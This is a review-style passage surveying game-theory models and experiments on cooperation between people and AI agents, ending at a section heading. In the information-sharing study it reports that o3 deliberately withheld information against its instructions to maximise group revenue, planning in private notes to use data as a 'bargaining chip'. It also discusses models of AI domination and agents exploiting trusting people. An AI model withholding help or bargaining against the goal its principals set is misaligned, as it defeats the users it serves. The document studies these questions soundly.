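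In these calculations, everyone meets everyone. Booker and colleagues also ran simulations on a 50-by-50 grid, where each agent plays only its four nearest neighbours, and on networks of 1,000 agents in which a few hubs have many connections. They set b at 2 and varied the share of AI agents from zero to 40%. On both kinds of network, Samaritans produced a lot of cooperation at β = 0.1 and barely prevented universal defection at high β. Booker and colleagues placed the AI agents at random, but warn that putting them on the hubs could change the outcome drastically.

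### Fairness in the ultimatum game

People also copy how others bargain. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, apply the same method to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the model, proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept a tenth. There are 100 people in each role. The roles are fixed, like those of employer and job applicant, and people copy only others in their own role.

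A generous AI proposer always offers half, and a strict AI receiver rejects anything less. With β at 0.1, one strict receiver was enough to make both groups of people fair, while one generous proposer made human proposers fair but only some of the receivers. With β at 100, generous proposers had no effect on their own, but 58 strict receivers still brought about fairness. A mixture of the two also worked if it totalled 58 agents.

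Generous proposers are less effective because they give receivers no reason to insist on half. When every proposer offers half, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, so leniency can spread by chance. Once enough receivers are lenient, low offers become profitable again.

Song and colleagues therefore designed a discriminatory proposer, which offers half to receivers who insist on it and a tenth to those who would accept a tenth, so lenient receivers earn less than strict ones. With β at 100, about eight of these agents were enough.

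The exact numbers should be treated with caution. If all 100 human receivers are lenient and 58 AI agents are strict, a low offer still earns more on average (0.57) than a fair one (0.5). Fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80 strict receivers. In a population where every human proposer makes low offers, insisting on half earns more only when there are more than 25 discriminatory proposers. Below these numbers, a population can become fair only through a long run of people copying others who earn less than they do, which is extraordinarily unlikely at β = 100. Either way, it takes fewer discriminatory proposers than strict receivers to make a population fair.

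Discriminatory proposers are also more sensitive to the size of the offers. Across a wide range of settings, they produced almost permanent fairness in about half of the cases, compared with 88% for generous and strict agents together. The comparison is uneven because the settings for generous and strict agents included up to 200 AI agents, while those for discriminatory proposers included no more than 100.

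Calling this behaviour fair is also odd. Hiring software that followed the discriminatory rule would offer the lowest wages to the people willing to accept the least. In the model, this leads all receivers to insist on more, because they can freely copy each other and lose only one deal by saying no, but someone who badly needs a job can't insist on more in the same way.

### Agents that mirror people

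Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a notice from Michigan State University, reports that AI agents in a public goods game "override natural human greed". The research, which Hintze and Adami (2024) describe in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, was a simulation of 1,024 players, and no people took part.

The players meet in groups of five, with one unit each and a multiplier of k. Every player has some probability of contributing, which starts at 50%. Players with higher scores are more likely to pass on their probability to the next generation, and 1% of the time a new random value replaces it. Hintze and Adami ran this for 10,000 generations while AI agents took the place of some of each player's partners. They compared three policies:

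- AI agents always contribute.
- Each player decides how likely the AI agents in their group are to contribute.
- AI agents mirror the player, contributing with the same probability.

In a group of five without AI, a player benefits from contributing only if k is at least 5. Adding agents that always contributed did not change this threshold. Suppose that k is 3 and two of the five are such agents. Their contributions add 1.2 to every player's payoff, whether or not that player contributes, and a player still earns 0.4 more by free-riding than by contributing. The second policy did no better, because players evolved to keep their own unit while making the agents contribute.

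Mirroring worked. With two mirroring agents in the group, a player who contributes one unit brings in two more. At k = 3, the player gets back 1.8 for a cost of 1. In general, if a share ρ of a player's partners are mirroring agents and the group has n members, contributing pays when

k ≥ n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

For a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the partners are mirroring agents, and to 1.67 if half are. If all of them are, a player earns more by contributing whenever contributing benefits the group, so selfish players contribute out of self-interest.

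The size of the effect depends on an unusual assumption about whom the agents mirror. In Hintze and Adami's model, only one player's score counts in each game, and all the AI agents in the group mirror that player. In a real group of three people and two AI agents, the agents couldn't mirror all three people if they behaved differently. If each agent instead mirrored one of the three at random, a person's contribution would bring in only two thirds of a unit from the agents on average, and k would have to be at least 3 instead of 1.67. The agents must also know what the player will do, and Hintze and Adami acknowledge that perfect knowledge of this is unrealistic. Finally, the agents' contributions are free for the players, whereas somebody would have to fund a real agent.

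For *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) ran a repeated four-player public goods game online with three people in each group. They conclude that cooperation depends on how group members behave, not on whether a member is human or AI. This supports a common simplification in hybrid models, that people respond to an AI agent's moves as they would to a person's.

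### When a few fixed cooperators are enough

The failure of agents that always contribute seems to contradict other work. Han and colleagues cite models in which a small share of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation, though they note that this can depend on the intensity of selection.

The disagreement comes mostly from whether people can copy AI agents. In Hintze and Adami's simulation, each new generation descends only from players, so nobody copies an agent. Fixed contributors raise everyone's payoff by the same amount and have no other influence. In Booker and colleagues' model, people copy AI agents as readily as they copy each other. Without that copying, Samaritans would not affect cooperation there either, because they don't change the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors.

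So a few fixed cooperators are enough only if people imitate them even when they would earn more by defecting. Han and colleagues mention an experiment in which players who always cooperated helped to sustain cooperation among more self-interested people. But the game was repeated, which gives selfish players another reason to cooperate, so the result doesn't show that they were imitating anyone.

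In the main model of *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), bots affect people's payoffs but nobody copies them. An extension allows copying as well. People and bots occupy random places in a network where everyone has z neighbours. Some bots reward cooperators and give defectors nothing, much like discriminatory AI. Others are neutral and give nothing to anyone.

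Without bots, cooperation does well on such a network only if b/c is greater than z. If it isn't, people cooperate more than half the time in the long run once the share of rewarding bots exceeds

(zc/b − 1) / (z − 1)

With four neighbours, the threshold is just under 5% when the benefit is 3.5 times the cost, and 33% when it is only twice the cost. As the number of neighbours grows, the threshold approaches c/b, the share of discriminatory AI that makes cooperation advantageous in Booker and colleagues' model. The two models therefore agree when everyone meets everyone. Thresholds are lower on sparse networks because cooperators with few neighbours form clusters and so meet each other more often.

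Even neutral bots, which do nothing, help cooperation. They take up places in the network, so people have fewer human neighbours and clusters of cooperators survive more easily. In the first example, cooperation passes one half only once neutral bots make up about 17% of the network.

Adding bots increases cooperation only up to a point. In a network of 800 with very weak selection, Fu and colleagues found the most cooperation when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Their approximate formula gives 42% cooperation without bots and about 78% when rewarding bots make up 45% of the network. Beyond the best share, bots increasingly separate cooperators from one another, which makes it harder for cooperation to spread. That share is much larger than the small fraction of agents that could tip a population whose members copy one another almost at random.

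### When only some people use cooperative agents

These models add AI agents to the population from outside, but in a market, people choose whether to use one. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies this choice for agents that decide when to run household appliances.

In their example, two households each have an appliance that uses 5 kilowatts for ten hours, and both prefer to start it at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when one appliance runs and $10 when both run at once. If both start at the preferred time, each household pays $500. If one moves to the other half of the day, both electricity bills fall to $250, but the household that moved also bears an inconvenience worth $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, yet neither household wants to move, because moving raises its own cost from $500 to $550.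 If they took turns, each would pay $400 on average.

Perera and colleagues reduce this to a repeated game. Each player's cost is 1 if both use the preferred time. If only one moves to another time, the mover's cost is 1 + p and the other's is 0. They set p at 0.5, so taking turns lowers the average cost by 25%, but one player has to move first. That player benefits only if the probability that the game continues, δ, is greater than p. Otherwise, the other player is too unlikely to get the chance to return the favour.

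Perera and colleagues simulated two populations whose members play against each other and learn from success. In 1,000 runs from random starting mixtures, with δ at 0.51, most ended with both sides always using the preferred time. With δ at 0.95, more runs ended in turn-taking. They then gave the agents a bonus for cooperating, which an agent receives if it has made a sacrifice and costs are below average for both itself and others. The agent can calculate this from total demand and prices, without knowing anyone's preferences. When both populations used such agents, they took turns even with δ at 0.51.

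The bonus for taking turns almost guarantees that result, because at δ = 0.51 it is worth 49 to an agent whose real costs are around 1. It exists only in the agent's training, and no household receives it as money, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether self-interested agents would learn to take turns.

The more informative case is the one in which only one population adopts the agents. Both sides then have lower costs than if nobody had adopted them, and Perera and colleagues conclude that early adopters face no structural penalty. But at low continuation probabilities the non-adopters gain more, because adopters are more likely to move first. The payoffs show how uneven this can be:

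| Continuation probability | Saving for the player who moves first | Saving for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **0.51** | less than 1% | 49% |
| **0.95** | 23% | 27% |

At δ = 0.3, the player who moves first would pay 15% more than if neither had cooperated. An adopter can therefore lose if the relationship is likely to be short. Even when nobody loses, each household would rather have its neighbour buy the cooperative agent, so choosing an agent recreates part of the original dilemma.

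### Models in which AI comes to dominate

All of the AI agents so far are there to help. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, instead asks when people and AI can develop together without one side dominating. Chakraborty calls the desirable outcome governed mutualism, meaning that both sides benefit while institutions limit what AI can do. The model has no strategies or copying. It describes the state of society by a list of quantities, x, and specifies how fast they change:

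dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

The list contains the physical security, trust and social legitimacy of every person and AI agent, along with how far each AI has developed. Here b stands for outside support, such as energy or legal permission, and the last term prevents runaway growth. The matrix A adds up self-limitation, governance and conflict, and subtracts the benefits that people and AI give each other.

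Chakraborty proves that if the three limiting terms together are stronger than the mutual benefits, society has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. "Stronger" here means that the smallest eigenvalue of the combined limiting terms exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the mutual benefits. An eigenvalue measures how strongly a matrix stretches quantities in a particular direction.

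For example, in a version with one person and one AI, suppose that each receives outside support of 1, loses 2 for every unit it already has, and gains 1 for every unit the other has. Without the cubic term, both settle at 1. If the gain rises to 1.9, both settle at 10. If it rises above 2, each side's growth adds to the other's faster than the losses can limit it, and only the cubic term stops the growth. If the gain stays at 1 and governance raises the loss from 2 to 10, both settle at about 0.11.

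Governance stabilises coexistence in this theorem because Chakraborty modelled it as a brake, which is also why too much governance suppresses everyone. Chakraborty modelled conflict the same way, so more conflict, strangely, also makes the condition for stable coexistence easier to meet. The theorem guarantees only that the equilibrium is stable, and that equilibrium could be miserable for people. The mutual-benefit term cannot represent an AI that gains by harming people, because its benefits run in both directions.

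Chakraborty also simulated a smaller version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7% to a state in which neither side benefited much. High initial AI development was the main cause of domination. The percentages depend on which starting points Chakraborty included, so they are not probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover this simulation either, because when its condition holds, all starting points lead to the same final state, and here they led to three different ones.

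In a separate comparison, the standard level of governance scored 0.99 on an index of coexistence. Removing governance lowered the score to 0.32, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.35. The index is high only when human viability, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is under control. A society without governance therefore scores badly partly by definition, and so does one in which people thrive with little AI. The measures of domination and conflict are more informative, and both rose when Chakraborty removed governance. They still depend on the strengths chosen for each term, and Chakraborty presents the simulations as illustrations of the mechanism, not as measurements of real societies.

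Astobiza (2025) takes up a similar worry in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, using an agent-based model with four types of agent: cooperators, defectors, free riders, and "super-reciprocators" that amplify cooperation. Cooperation lasted only when the resource level was set to at least 6. Sparse populations tended to reach a consensus, and crowded ones split into competing groups. A measure of how closely the agents' behaviour converged stayed between 0.28 and 0.37.

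In a blog post about the study, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Astobiza says the pattern suggests that human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at aligning and optimising. The simulation can't show this, because none of its four types represents people. It does show that agents with these rules cooperate when resources are plentiful and compete when resources are scarce. Testing whether AI displaces human judgment would require agents that represent people, and decisions that those people could keep or hand over to a machine. The post also describes a population of 157,000 agents, whereas the paper's abstract gives 157,097 as the number of iterations.

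## How people and language models play when nothing supports cooperation

In the evolutionary models, AI agents follow rules that researchers wrote, so those models can't show how real AI agents behave. Experiments with language models can show that, and experiments with people show how people treat machines. The games below leave out almost everything that might support cooperation. The players can't talk, fine each other or sign contracts, and in many of the games they meet only once. The level of cooperation in these games is the baseline for judging any remedy.

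### From generous to selfish models

Language models have tended to be more cooperative than people, as Huynh, Pham and colleagues note in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Earlier models were often more forgiving as well, and Fontana, Pierri and Aiello titled their 2025 paper on the prisoner's dilemma *Nicer than Humans*. But in CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once.

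An agent that wants as many points as possible should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so defection doesn't necessarily mean that models have become less friendly. An agent that cooperates either has misunderstood the game or is pursuing another goal, and its moves alone don't reveal which. Much therefore depends on what users ask their agents to do.

### When users copy the agents that earn most

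Willis and colleagues had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write selfish and group-minded strategies for the public goods game and two other games. They worded each attitude in four ways, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", so that the result would not depend on a single word. The models produced 9,216 strategies, which a developer could read and test before any agent used them.

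The models followed their prompts. In a four-player public goods game, Willis and colleagues tested each strategy against every possible record of how many others had contributed. GPT's group-minded strategies contributed 67% of the time and its selfish ones 9%. Claude's figures were almost the same, at 68% and 8%, but Gemini's were closer together, at 39% and 14%.

Willis and colleagues then mixed group-minded and selfish strategies. Total payoffs for Claude and GPT collapsed when the group-minded share fell to around 40%, probably because many of these strategies contribute only if enough others do. Groups of selfish GPT strategies earned close to the lowest possible total. Selfish Gemini strategies did much better because they contributed more often in most rounds.

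The other two games have different incentives. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit worth two units if at least half the group gives up one unit each. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back, but one round of heavy harvesting by everyone can destroy it permanently. The table shows the outcome of each game after 2,000 cycles in which users copied those with higher payoffs.

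| Game | Group size | Users with group-minded agents | Total payoff (worst possible = 0%, best = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Small groups help because group-minded users sometimes end up together. If they make up half the population, about one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of them, and its high payoffs attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64. Small groups help less in the collective-risk game, because its group-minded strategies tend to contribute more than the target requires, so a selfish player can hold back without causing the group to fail.

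In large public goods games, 11% of users stayed group-minded. Under the imitation rule, random changes of attitude are enough to keep their share near that level even if selfish users earn 0.04 more on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The 11% is therefore not evidence that group-minded users' agents had any advantage.

The same models wrote both kinds of strategy, so the decline of cooperation here comes from users' choices, not from any preference of the models. The results varied with the strength of selection, but the risk was always greater in larger groups. No model won in every setting. Selfish GPT agents made up more than 80% of the population in the large collective-risk game, while selfish Claude agents were the most common in the large common-pool game, at 38%.

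### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

Models may cooperate more when nobody tells them what to aim for. Huynh and colleagues tested this with another collective-risk game, which researchers first designed to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability p.

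If the group splits the target equally, each player contributes 20 units and keeps 20, compared with an expected 40(1−p) if nobody contributes. Contributing therefore benefits the group only if p is above one half. Even then, a player who expects nobody else to contribute does best to keep everything, so the group faces a trust problem like the one in a stag hunt.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. Their standard prompt told the agents that the group "must" reach the target, but gave no individual goal. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, whether the chance of disaster was 10% or 90%. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed much more. People were far more sensitive to the risk in the original experiment, which had the same rules. Half of the human groups reached the target when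 the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

The clearest test was a risk of zero, where a contribution costs the player something and helps nobody.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Same, when told that only its own payoff matters | Games reaching the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
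| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Four of the models paid anyway, which neither caution nor concern for the others can explain. It looks more like a habit of dividing any target equally. The habit doesn't depend on moral language, since most models still paid after Huynh and colleagues replaced words such as "must" and "disaster" with neutral ones. Adding a sentence saying that only the agent's own cash mattered had a much larger effect, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk (7.7 units) and its full share at high risk (20.1).

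When asked, Claude, Gemini and GPT could mostly tell whether paying the fair share or paying nothing had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but in play they paid about the same whichever was higher. A very cautious player might do that at a 10% risk of losing everything, but not at zero risk.

If every agent contributes exactly its share, the group misses the target as soon as one agent contributes less. Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, so groups of only Qwen agents almost always missed the target. Groups of only Gemini agents always reached it, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could make up for the shortfall.

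Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if users copied higher earners. When the whole population was one group of six agents, copying favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least compared with the others in its group. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if users had picked a model at random. When 30 agents met in random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

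This seems to conflict with Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups are worse for cooperation, but they varied the number of players in a game, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six and varied the size of the surrounding population. A player who contributes less than the rest of its group always finishes ahead of them, even if it makes the whole group fail. That is enough for its strategy to spread when users can copy only members of that group. In a larger population, they can also copy someone from a group that succeeded.

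### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all of these games, a player can lose something by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that disadvantage. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, and each always has two tasks to complete. A task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold, and a public directory lists who has each piece. Agents can ask for information and send it for free, and the sender keeps a copy. Their instructions are to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

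The best policy is to ask for all missing information, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks. To find out why the models did worse, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. If the program makes all the requests, a poor result suggests that agents are withholding information. If the program answers all the requests, a poor result suggests that they are bad at asking for information or submitting tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

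| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when it didn't have to rely on other copies of itself to answer. Its written reasoning also suggests that it withheld information on purpose. About 39% of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain, and in one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

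The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, so bargaining only slowed everyone down, though it might make sense for a selfish agent that expects to need favours in later rounds. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Stating the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83%. Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated, completed slightly fewer tasks with the bonus.

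The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In normal play it answered about 95% of requests, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests instead. An agent that was simply unwilling to share should have done badly in both cases, so the test doesn't separate unwillingness from incompetence as clearly as Yadav and colleagues suggest. Perhaps the stream of automatic requests changed how o3-mini responded.

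### Do more capable models cooperate less?

The most striking evidence that stronger models cooperate less is that o3 achieved 17% of the possible output, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. But the two models did almost equally badly when the program made the requests, which was meant to be the purest test of willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, was also the most cooperative.

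Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between performance in the game and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. This result isn't evidence that capability reduces cooperation, but it doesn't rule that out.

Public goods games provide better evidence for a decline. In a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, which also let players sanction each other, models trained to reason at length before answering free-rode more. According to *Algorithmic cooperation*, several kinds of computer players cooperate less than people when cooperation is very risky or isn't in a player's interest.

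Both findings fit the explanation that more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively, and that whether they cooperate depends on the game and on what their users want. A player who understands a public goods game better will see that keeping the money always earns more. In a game where contributing earns more, the same understanding should lead to more cooperation. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved this way in the collective-risk game once the prompt told it to care only about its own payoff.

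The explanation doesn't cover o3, which was better at the task than its results suggest but still didn't follow its instructions. The explanation also needs testing on stronger systems. Willis et al. and Huynh et al. used mostly small, cheap models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers, and the models in the information-sharing study date from 2025.

### Why people exploit machines

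People often cooperate less when they think their partner is a machine rather than a person, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, found it in a public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants.

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and are happy to take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments, with almost 2,000 people in total, that tested which explanation is right. Participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

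The trust game separates the two motives well. The first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Since the second player already knows the first has cooperated, fear of betrayal can't affect the second player's choice.

Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI, even though 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner. As first players, people trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person, because they stood to gain from doing so.

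The same pattern appeared in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 201 participants, where 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. That result is weaker, because it is statistically significant only in the one-sided test that Karpus and colleagues used. With a two-sided test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be 5.5%, just above the usual 5% limit. In chicken, where a player does best to yield to an aggressive opponent, cooperation fell from 69% with a person to 56% with an AI.

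People might also defect because they enjoy beating a machine. The stag hunt tests this, because a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the cooperator but less than they would have earned by cooperating. In this game, 86% of participants cooperated with a person and 80% with an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have cared more about how much they earned than about beating the other player.

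Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the second player can be kind at some risk and with nothing to gain. The first player then decides whether to return the kindness. When the second player was a person, 43% of those shown kindness returned it, compared with 22% when the second player was an AI. People who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than people who exploited a human.

People still exploit AI agents when the earnings benefit others, so the fact that an AI has no use for money is probably not the only reason they do it. In later sessions, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and second players in the trust game still exploited it. *Exploiting the machine*, a 2026 study from Jaume I University in Spain, gave the machine's earnings to real people, and the penalty persisted.

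The label on a partner affects cooperation even when the partner's behaviour doesn't change. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4 Turbo, described in turn as a person, a rule-based program and a language model. The description affected most measures of cooperation, though the sample was small. Mutzner and colleagues found no such effect in their public goods game, but each group contained three people, so anyone who exploited the AI also took money from two other humans.

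### Japan and the United States

The penalty may not be universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans in the original experiments. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Game and role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
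|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Japanese second players were significantly more likely than Americans to repay an AI's trust. They were ten percentage points less likely to repay an AI than a person, but this gap was not statistically significant. The researchers also combined these second players with the people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this combined group, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. These data are compatible with no penalty for AI, but also with one of about 20 points. The evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States is therefore stronger than the evidence that Japan has none.

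Americans felt bad about exploiting people but not about exploiting machines, while Japanese participants felt much the same about both. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues mention the influence of animism and of the Buddhist idea that objects can have souls, but they also cite a survey in which people in Japan viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did, so the difference has no simple cultural explanation.

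### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

In these experiments the AI played for itself or for an institution, but in practice an AI agent usually acts for a person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Their 3,552 participants played an ultimatum game, a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game, in which both players try to pick the same item from a list. In some matches ChatGPT made one player's decision, but the money still went to the two human players.

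In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) reports that people were less cooperative and less trusting in all five games when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding. They expected ChatGPT to be selfish. In the stag hunt, for example, they assumed that it would defect and settled for the hare. But ChatGPT usually chose generously, so in most of the games people's distrust caused the losses. The exception was the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular item.

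These people expected the machine to be selfish, whereas Karpus and colleagues' participants expected it to be as cooperative as a person. The difference may come from how the AI was described. Karpus and colleagues told most participants that the AI was being developed to reason like people, but those who received no such description were no more pessimistic. Timing may also matter, since both sets of trust-game and prisoner's dilemma results from the United States and Japan date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and people may have formed a different view of AI since then. A third possibility is that people distrust someone who lets a machine decide. No experiment covered here tests these explanations against each other.

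When people didn't know whether ChatGPT was involved, the penalty disappeared and they treated their partner like any other person. Players who could let ChatGPT decide for them did so about 40% of the time, and more often if the other player wouldn't find out. Laws that require companies to disclose the use of AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, could therefore reduce cooperation. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), people cooperated with AI agents about as often as with other people only when the agents had a fair persona, rather than a selfish or cooperative one. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) finds that communication is the main influence on cooperation with an AI.

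### A single encounter between a person and an agent

Suppose an AI agent plays Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma against one of their American participants. Mutual cooperation pays 70 points each and mutual defection 30. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 points and the other player gets nothing. If the agent always defects, as recent models tend to in games played once, both players defect 64% of the time. In the other 36%, the person cooperates and the agent exploits them. The agent earns 55 points on average and the person 19. Two people playing each other would both defect about 26% of the time and earn about 50 points each on average.

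If the agent always cooperates instead, the person earns 89 points on average and the agent 25. Their combined total is higher than when the agent defects, but a user choosing an agent for this one game would pick the defector. That would be true even if people treated machines better, because defecting earns 30 points more against any opponent.

In the trust game, the machine penalty changes what an agent should do. A first player earns 30 points by ending the game, so trusting earns more on average only if more than 43% of second players choose the equal split. With American second players, a human who trusts earns about 53 points on average, while an AI that trusts earns 24. With Japanese second players, the AI would earn about 39. An agent designed only to maximize its own points should therefore trust Japanese players and end the game with Americans, even though the American players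 would earn more if it trusted them.

People who move first face the opposite danger. In the American sample, 78% trusted the AI, and most of them did well because it imitated human second players. An agent that maximised its own points would always take all 100 and leave them nothing. People who have learned to expect kindness from older models would be especially vulnerable to such an agent.

Selfish players have more reason to cooperate in the stag hunt. In Karpus and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation earns each player 100 points and a player who defects gets 50, so cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Since 80% of people cooperated with the AI, even a selfish agent would have done best to cooperate. But ChatGPT's partners defected because they expected it to defect, and a cooperative agent that meets a stranger only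 once has no record to show that it cooperates.

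## Repeated play, reputation and inspection of the other player

A selfish player may cooperate if defecting would bring retaliation later, either from the same partner in another round or from strangers who have heard about the defection. AI agents can have another reason to cooperate, because the other player can sometimes read or run an agent's program before deciding whether to trust it.

### How long a relationship has to last

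Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection.

A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1−δ). A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

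δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. A player who defects gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so they gain nothing overall if the game lasts at least one more round on average.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. Choosing between grim trigger and constant defection is therefore like choosing between the stag and the hare in a stag hunt. If the sucker's payoff is 0, grim trigger is the better choice when the other player uses it with a probability of at least (1−δ)/δ. This minimum is one third when δ is 0.75 and one ninth when δ is 0.9, so players need less trust in each other when they expect a longer relationship.

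Repetition can also support unfair outcomes. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that some equilibria leave one player barely better off than under mutual defection. This follows from the folk theorem, which says that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if δ is high enough and each player gets more than the others could limit them to.

Cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is the last. If they know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because nobody can punish them afterwards. A defection in round 99 therefore brings no extra punishment, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. An agent hired for a fixed number of transactions faces this problem, but one whose contract might always be renewed does not.

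### Forgiving mistakes

Grim trigger works badly if players make mistakes. If each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, about half of all pairs will be stuck in permanent defection after 35 rounds.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It forgives a defector who returns to cooperation, but when two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. The next accident is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore mutual cooperation. In the long run, each player cooperates only half the time, however rare the accidents are.

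A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round. After an accident, both players defect once and then both cooperate again. However, it forgives deliberate defectors just as quickly. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, a defector earns 3 and then 1 over two rounds, while a cooperator earns 2 in each. Defecting is therefore better if the game might end before the second round.

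### Learning algorithms compared with people

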